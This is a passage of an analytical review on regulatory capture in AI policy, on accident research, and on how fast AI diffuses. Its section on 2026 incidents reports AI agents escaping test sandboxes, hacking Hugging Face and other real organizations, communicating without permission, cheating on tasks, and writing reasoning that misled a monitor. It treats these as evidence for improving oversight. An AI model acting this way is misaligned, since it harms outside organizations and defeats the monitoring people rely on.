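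Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof may be too strict to be useful. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, explains that a critic must say what the public interest requires and then show that the industry caused the regulator to abandon it. Carpenter and Moss admit that perhaps no case passes this test without controversy. If so, the lack of proven cases is weak evidence about how common capture is. An AI researcher who follows their advice should therefore treat the prediction of capture as tentative, without assuming that regulators will do their job.

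### Influence on AI policy

The first systematic study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, found plenty of company influence but not yet much capture. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts described companies setting the agenda, for example by influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

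Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the licenses Stigler's theory predicts. In Europe, for example, companies had pressed regulators to exempt open-source models broadly and to raise the threshold of computing power above which a model counted as advanced.

The interviews also show why proof is hard to get. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than 7. Critics who disagree about what is in the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy goes against it. The sample was small and included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study records what informed outsiders believed in early 2024.

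In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and searched for them in 100 news articles about three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or self-serving readings of existing law. This shows that journalists often report behavior that could lead to regulatory capture. The count can't show how often companies got their way, because a company can argue that a rule is bad for innovation and lose the argument. Such a company could also be right about the rule.

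In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific theory, information capture, the theory that companies win by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can. American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI matters and used language models to extract the evidence cited in them. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

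This counts against information capture through public comments, as Tran and colleagues say, but they don't extend the conclusion to other channels. Companies also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. The study left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, where a company might put its most technical material. It also counted citations without measuring their effect. Tran and colleagues mention a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

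Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations, in which case a study of companies alone will underestimate the industry's effort.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect more regulatory capture in AI than in most industries. The technology changes quickly, the companies understand it better than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, and the people best able to help work for the companies. If that is the main route to capture, an agency with its own experts would be both more effective and harder to capture.

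### What governments and the public did in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a partial test, and they include several responses of the kind Polanyi would expect. Employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of development. Illinois enacted an AI audit law, SB 315. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and in Texas approvals of new data centers were put on hold.

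These responses put pressure on different things. The employees have no legal power, but they know what happens inside the companies, and the companies still need them. Their letter matters most if it leads some of them to give regulators information or to refuse certain work. The pause in Texas requires little knowledge of AI, because an official can refuse a building permit without understanding what the computers inside will do. That makes it an easy form of resistance, but companies can build elsewhere. People may also oppose a data center because of the electricity it uses, and stop once someone solves that problem.

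Other events fit the expectation of weak resistance. The AI Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers decide whom to hire. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a new law has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The delay is not good evidence of capture. Companies had wanted more time, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) links the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that explain how to comply. A government with no sympathy for the industry might also postpone duties that nobody yet knew how to meet. If the duties are postponed again after the standards arrive, missing standards will not explain the new delay.

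In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. The accord resembles the arrangement Olney recommended to the railroads, since it could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while leaving the companies to supervise themselves. It could also be a first step toward a law requiring auditors, because a company that has already hired them has less reason to oppose one.

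The European law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Legislators acted quickly on a visible harm and put off duties that deal partly with less visible ones. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts this pattern. He argues that each visible crisis uses up money and experts until governments can no longer deal with slow changes. In his simulation, people's capacity to govern falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those figures follow from assumptions he chose, so they illustrate his theory but don't test it. The European law fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the bans took money or experts away from work on the delayed duties.

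The events of 2026 make it hard to maintain that society will simply look on, but they don't show that its response is strong enough. Jedlička himself thinks protests so far are too small to halt the spread of AI. Some of the year's pressure may also have come from the incidents at AI developers, and could fade if a year with fewer incidents follows.

### What it takes to apply a rule

A state can announce a rule with a vote or a signature, but it needs regulatory capacity to apply that rule, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal authority to enforce it. An agency can have some of these and lack others.

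The European Commission has the authority to push back against AI developers but may not have enough staff to do it. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, order the developer to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had a little over 125 people, whose work includes promoting AI as well as supervising it. The companies they supervise include several of the richest in the world, which compete with the Office for experts and can pay them far more.

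Information is even scarcer. The developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice adds outside evaluations. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this part of the system comparatively thorough, but warns that outside evaluators check only at set intervals and may miss misuse that develops slowly in between. If a developer describes a model's limitations only in general terms, businesses that build products on it have few ways to demand more detail.

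An audit law such as Illinois's could improve the information available, depending on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and what they may see. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Someone in government still has to read the reports and have the power to act on them.

An agency's capacity to enforce a rule can strongly affect whether a company obeys it. Suppose a company would gain €100 million by breaking a rule, the fine is €500 million, and the agency has enough staff to catch 5 percent of violations. The expected fine is €25 million, so breaking the rule pays. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost to only €50 million. Hiring enough staff to catch 30 percent of violations raises it to €150 million, and the company does better to comply. If legislators instead add a second rule and no staff, the agency may catch only 2.5 percent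 of violations of each, and the expected fine for breaking either one falls to €12.5 million. The example exaggerates, because companies also care about their reputations and many obey the law without doing this sum, but it shows how adding a rule without adding staff can weaken the existing rules.

This reorders the priorities for AI safety researchers. Where a government already has rules that it can't apply, another policy proposal will usually achieve less than helping an agency hire engineers, run its own tests and get access to companies' records. A foundation could pay for training and secondments, and researchers could work in the agency for a few years. Wei and colleagues also recommend technical expertise in government and civil society as a defense against regulatory capture. Sahoo would go further and protect the budgets of agencies that work on prevention, so that the money can't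 be diverted to a crisis elsewhere.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) writes that public anger with social media companies around 2018 produced blunt laws, such as a German one on illegal online speech, while companies took years to start cooperating on safety. She advises regulators to gather expertise before they make rules. But public anger creates pressure for new laws whether or not regulators are ready, so an agency with the expertise to write better ones has to be in place before a scandal.

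Even a well-staffed agency that enforces its rules perfectly can miss dangers those rules don't cover. Developers of high-risk systems must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* describes pricing software at German gas stations that learned to keep margins high at customers' expense, a harm caused by several systems interacting. Structural risk is even harder to cover with such a rule, because no designer of a hiring tool can prevent the whole labor market from needing fewer people. Policy research on structural risk is still needed, and it would be more useful if it specified what an agency would have to measure.

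A capable agency could also abuse its powers, so courts and legislatures need power over it. Kulveit and colleagues give a similar warning about relying on the state in general.

### Capture, correction or lack of capacity

The events of the next few years should help to show which theory fits AI better.

| What to look at | Favors correction | Favors capture |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's delayed duties | They apply in full on the new dates | They slip again or shrink after the standards are ready |
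| Information | The agency tests models itself | The agency relies on companies' own summaries |
| Penalties | The agency makes a large developer change a profitable product | The agency acts only against small companies |
| Voluntary promises | Legislators turn them into law | Companies cite them as a reason not to legislate |
| Careers | Experts join the agency and stay | Officials regularly leave for the companies they supervised |

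By Carpenter and Moss's standard, no single item in the right-hand column would prove capture. An agency may rely on companies' summaries because it has no staff who can run tests. Voters who dislike taxes, or a parliament busy with other issues, can leave an agency underfunded without any influence from the industry.

If the agency only lacked capacity, it should start to investigate large companies, and sometimes win, once it has more money and staff. If it has the people, information and legal power and still leaves those companies alone, capture becomes the better explanation, and more funding would mostly be wasted. The remedies would then be ones that reduce the companies' influence, such as limits on officials moving to companies they regulated and independent funding for groups that oppose those companies. Capture could also occur earlier, if companies persuade legislators to refuse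 the agency the extra money. Researchers who want to tell the two problems apart should therefore follow agencies' budgets, and who lobbies over them, as closely as the laws.

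## What research on accidents says about AI developers

When AI safety researchers look for the causes of an accident, they mostly examine the model and ask how to train it differently, while sociologists and engineers who study accidents in other industries mostly examine the organization that ran the machine. Several AI developers had serious accidents in 2026 and published accounts of them, so we can compare the two approaches on the same events.

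### When small faults meet

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so a fault in one place can have effects elsewhere that nobody foresaw or can understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another quickly, with little chance to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

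His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps supplying cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on those pumps closed after maintenance two days earlier. Thirteen seconds into the accident, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed, and the leak continued for more than two hours before anyone shut it off.

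Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow central orders immediately. He thought no organization could do both well, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin answered him by studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, where even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool that a jet engine could have sucked in, officers sent the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him in a ceremony. On this view, an organization can keep strict rules for routine work and still let whoever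 sees a danger take charge.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider these findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason for caution is that an aircraft carrier on exercise loses little by stopping to search the deck, while a company trying to release a product before its rivals loses more by pausing.

### Safeguards that add danger

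The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favor the high-reliability view. But Sagan found many near-accidents that fit Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence of his base and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake caused the order to take off to sound instead. Pilots ran to fighters carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive toward the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

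Some of the danger came from the safeguards. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, and it had destroyed the base, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, and might well have thought a war had started.

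Sagan later applied the idea to guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He gave three reasons why adding guards may reduce security. First, a single cause can defeat all the guards, for example if one of the new guards helps the attackers. Second, guards may work less carefully because they expect others to notice what they miss. Third, managers who feel safer may take more risks.

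Suppose one careful inspector misses 10 percent of faults. Three equally careful inspectors who work independently would together miss only 0.1 percent. But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and so misses half the faults, the three together miss 12.5 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector.

A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments show only that plants should think carefully about how many guards they need. More guards might still make a plant substantially safer.

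### How a known fault becomes acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joint. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against it. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers.

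After the Challenger accident, many people concluded that NASA managers had broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan suspected this too, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. When a shuttle came back with a damaged ring in 1981, engineers studied it and decided that the joint was still safe enough, partly because it had a second ring. Some later flights came back with worse damage, and the engineers judged it against damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She also found that dividing work among many offices kept people from learning what their colleagues knew, or from seeing why it mattered.

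Vaughan's engineers had a damaged part to study, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer, points to accidents in which every part works. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because sensors registered the jolt of the craft's legs unfolding and the software treated that signal as a landing, shutting off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The sensors and software both met their specifications. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both older schools for confusing reliability with safety. Leveson regards safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and wants engineers to ask what keeps each part's behavior within safe limits.

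If she is right, nobody can call a model safe without saying where and how people will run it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, say that safety science generally takes the same view. They also point out that the field has traditionally dealt with harm to health, property and the environment. Its findings therefore don't directly test whether people will lose political influence, though they do test whether AI developers can keep control of their own systems under commercial pressure.

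### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the agents cheating, continuing to work on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

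OpenAI also names causes within the company. It had software for monitoring what models write as they reason, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board. They fixed the faults they knew of, the tests resumed, and within days the agents found new ways to communicate and get online.

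Vaughan's account of divided work fits this well. The normalization of deviance is less evident, because OpenAI says the warning did not reach the right people, not that they judged it acceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they didn't. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

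Other developers had used the same contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also attacked outside organizations during Irregular's tests, and Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed similar incidents from May. The attack on Hugging Face was a separate event. One contractor's mistake affected all four companies, so their tests were not independent checks on the technology.

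Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* names several causes. Internet access was on by mistake, the name invented for a fictional target matched a real website, and Irregular and its customers had not communicated clearly enough about each test's setup. The post also says that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Monitoring is difficult because a model that is supposed to attack things always looks suspicious. The Record quotes the head of a security company who called the post "full of excuses."

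Anthropic says that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. When two companies can check and neither has to, each can easily leave the job to the other, as Sagan's guards might, though Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that this happened.

### The model's share

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give a model the goals its designers intend. In September it withdrew much of that judgment. It had accepted the models' written statements that everything around them was simulated. On closer study, it found that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

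The models also behaved differently after the same kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and kept attacking it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Organizational causes can't explain these differences. They also can't fully explain an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorized actions.

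Two experiments give a rough idea of how much the model and its surroundings each matter. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. OpenAI kept the model the same and found that giving it the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

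The OpenAI result shows that anyone who studied only the model would have missed a very large part of the risk. These figures don't show that surroundings matter more, because the companies ran different tests on their own products. Developers also can't use every safeguard all the time, because they run these tests to find out what a model can do without safeguards.

Even the model's behavior had an organizational cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it could not properly succeed. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse but within the range Anthropic had seen before, and the company chose that version. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. This is the closest parallel to *Challenger*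 in the 2026 reports, because staff compared a small deterioration with what they had previously accepted and saw no reason to stop.

### What the theories predict

A technical account of these events predicts fewer accidents as developers train better models and close known gaps. Accident research also predicts, among other things, that someone in the organization will usually have seen a warning. This was true at OpenAI. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone there had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs.

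The prediction that missed warnings precede accidents is easy to confirm after the fact, because large organizations receive odd reports all the time and investigators will nearly always find one that pointed to the accident. If OpenAI's staff had reported 500 oddities that spring and handled 499 of them correctly, the one they missed would be weak evidence of a badly run company. A fair test would need records of the warnings that no accident followed, which the companies have not published.

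Perrow's theory has a similar weakness. If a dangerous plant runs for decades without an accident, its defenders can say that it was lucky or never very complex. But his idea of coupling leads to a testable prediction about AI. A reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, whereas a company can stop a test of an AI system with little harm beyond delay. OpenAI's agents were back online by July 8, and the company began to stop the tests on July 19. It had plenty of time to intervene, and the only obstacle was that it did not know it needed to. In Perrow's terms, the system was complex but not tightly coupled, so his theory predicts that high-reliability remedies, such as letting more people stop the work, have a good chance of succeeding.

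That would change if hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on AI that they couldn't switch off without serious harm. The same model with the same flaws would then be more dangerous, but tests of the model alone would not detect the added danger. Competition between companies could produce that danger without anyone deciding to accept it. Accident research bears most directly on structural risk in cases like this.

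### Parts with aims of their own

One objection is that accident research deals with parts that have no aims, such as the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island. Engineers add a second safeguard because two independent faults rarely coincide, but an agent that searches for gaps can find one in each safeguard. OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses to get out. This objection is a version of the argument that AI is too new for past findings to apply.

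Unlike a faulty valve, an AI model can produce written reasoning that misleads the system monitoring it. For example, when Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The system flagged about 50 percent after Anthropic removed the reasoning.

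Accident researchers can reply that they have always studied parts with aims, because they study people. The managers Vaughan studied wanted to keep to a schedule, and Sagan's article on guards deals with attackers and traitors. Leveson's method is meant to keep a part's behavior within limits, whatever the reason it misbehaves. And Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the task it had set them, so their aims came from a test that the organizations had created.

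The reply applies better to the systems of 2026 than to later ones. Sailors who report a lost tool don't want their own ship to burn, and an AI system may have no comparable interest in avoiding an accident. A crew of thousands will also usually include someone who objects, while thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw. Copies don't always act alike, though, since some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part. If future systems have goals that nobody gave them, organizations will still need good safeguards, but they will also have to know much more about the models' goals.

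### What developers have borrowed

Some developers were already using methods from safety engineering before the summer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its models' training tasks for about a month because staff were producing tasks faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and required every repaired task to pass a new review. To test the effects of such problems, it later trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while the company's released models behaved much better. The checking therefore seems worthwhile, although Anthropic says that reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms. The effort also focused on training, even though the accidents happened during testing.

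After the accidents, OpenAI gave its staff a rule that resembles the one on aircraft carriers. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, responders should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, make sure the task has a solution, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. Neither company has yet published enough about its experience with these rules to show how well they work.

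More safeguards will help only if someone makes sure they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, much as closed valves disabled the backup pumps at Three Mile Island. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) urges AI developers to borrow redundancy from aviation and nuclear power, though Sagan's work suggests doing so with care. Kasirzadeh also proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one pilots use. This seems safer than adding redundancy, and it might have helped Irregular's customers, who could have learned of the open connection from whichever of them noticed it first.

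Regulators already apply safety engineering to some of the machines that contain AI. Fearnley and Habli cite international standards for industrial electronics and cars, and companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties. But a new company working with AI doesn't automatically adopt older industries' methods. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* describes Carl Macrae's study of the fatal Uber crash. The study found gaps in safety expertise and leadership and no formal system for managing safety.

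Developers have also begun to write something like a safety case, a document in which a company argues from evidence that its system is safe enough. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January. METR's statement was still correct because it referred to public use, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for them. NASA had a similar record of 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

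Outside investigators can find organizational causes only if they are allowed to look for them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. The missed warning in late May fell outside those dates, so the public knows about it mainly from OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, allowing METR to interview employees and read records from before and after the incidents. In both cases, the company under investigation set the scope. An agency with the regulatory capacity to set the scope itself could find out who knew what, and when, even if the company preferred to focus on its model.

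## Whether AI spreads slowly enough for earlier cases to apply

Many responses to earlier technologies took decades. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors 31 years after its first factory law, and Johnson estimates that British workers waited about 120 years to share in the gains from machines. If AI spreads as slowly as those machines did, people will have a similar amount of time to respond, and for much of it they will still hold the jobs that let them strike, leak documents or refuse orders. If AI spreads much faster, the earlier cases still show what people can achieve, but they don't show whether people can achieve it in time.

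### From invention to diffusion

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

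Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use through society, which may require new laws and reorganized firms. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan's example of early adoption is people using AI to make simple apps for themselves.

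Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention need not lead to faster diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Test scores therefore can't settle whether that view is right, and evidence about how organizations use AI is a better guide.

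They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on the doctor having noticed the problem first. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expose them to harder conditions only gradually.

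How soon an organization adopts AI can depend on what a mistake costs it. Suppose an AI system saves $100 whenever it gets a decision right, and it is wrong 5 percent of the time. If a mistake costs an office $50, the office gains an average of $92.50 per decision. If a mistake costs a hospital $10,000, the hospital loses an average of $405 per decision and won't break even until the error rate falls to about 1 percent. Models could therefore improve for years without giving the hospital a reason to adopt one. Once the error rate fell below about 1 percent, the hospital would have a reason to adopt the system quickly, so slow adoption until then would be a poor guide to what came next.

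Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an exception for harms that are hard to trace to a product. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers if it was. When social media harms a society, researchers still argue about the cause years later. Competition pushed social media companies to rely more on recommendation software, and regulators were slow to act. Structural risk resembles the social media case because nobody can trace a gradual loss of political influence to one faulty product. Caution about serious errors will slow AI in hospitals much more than it slows harms of this kind.

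### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. If they are right, employers and governments will still need people, and the dependence argument is less alarming.

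This forecast partly depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this finding doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes the prediction riskier to rely on.

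Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from AI even if it remains a normal technology. They list inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decay of democracy, and say these would matter far more than a runaway machine. This list overlaps heavily with the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such harms could become an existential catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely.

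### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with many AI safety researchers about what governments should do. One approach is nonproliferation, which keeps the most capable systems in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source.

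*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares restricting access to AI with nuclear nonproliferation. Nonproliferation works partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and the paper estimates that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working. Computer security, by contrast, improved because companies paid people to report flaws and defenders searched their own systems with the same automated tools attackers used. Similar measures against biological attack would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

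Resilience also has an advantage for structural risk, because restricting access leaves powerful AI with a few companies and the governments that license them. Davidson and colleagues fear this concentration of power in their work on coups. But resilience requires many agencies to spend money and cooperate for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this. Delaying access by a few months could also do a lot to help a hospital that is still repairing its systems. The two approaches conflict most when restrictions become permanent.

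### How long electricity took

The main historical support for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and compared them with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. According to *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, a summary of David's work, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, and took until the 1920s to reach half.

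The delay came mainly from the design of factories rather than from the motors. History News Network describes how a steam-powered factory ran every machine from one large engine, through belts that all turned at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the belts short. An owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving machines their own motors and laying out the building to suit the flow of work. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing old factories that still worked was unprofitable. Once enough owners had rebuilt, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s.

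David's history supports the claim that organizations change more slowly than machines. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take to spread, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, while factory owners had to wait for power lines and put up new buildings. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later Stanford paper, defends the comparison between electrification and computers against skeptics who thought the two had little in common.

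### What the latest figures show

Capability, use and profit have grown at very different speeds.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that the best AI completes half the time | About 1 hour (model released February 2025) | At least 16 hours (model tested March 2026) |
| US firms using AI in any business function | About 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Respondents to McKinsey's survey reporting any effect of AI on their organization's earnings | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

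The figures on task length come from METR, the organization that reviewed Anthropic's safety case. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be, measured by the experts' time, for an AI system to succeed at it half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

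These figures cover only software, where it is fairly easy to check whether an answer works. Succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs, and the tasks that a model completes four times out of five are much shorter. The estimates are also very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an estimate of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.4. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough to test them. The figures are good evidence that capability is growing quickly, but they don't measure how much of a lawyer's or an official's job AI could do.

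The figures on firms come from a survey that the US Census Bureau repeats every two weeks. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services, so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put use at 18 percent of firms around the end of 2025 and reported that firms expected it to reach 22 percent within six months. Use did reach 22 percent by the following summer, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

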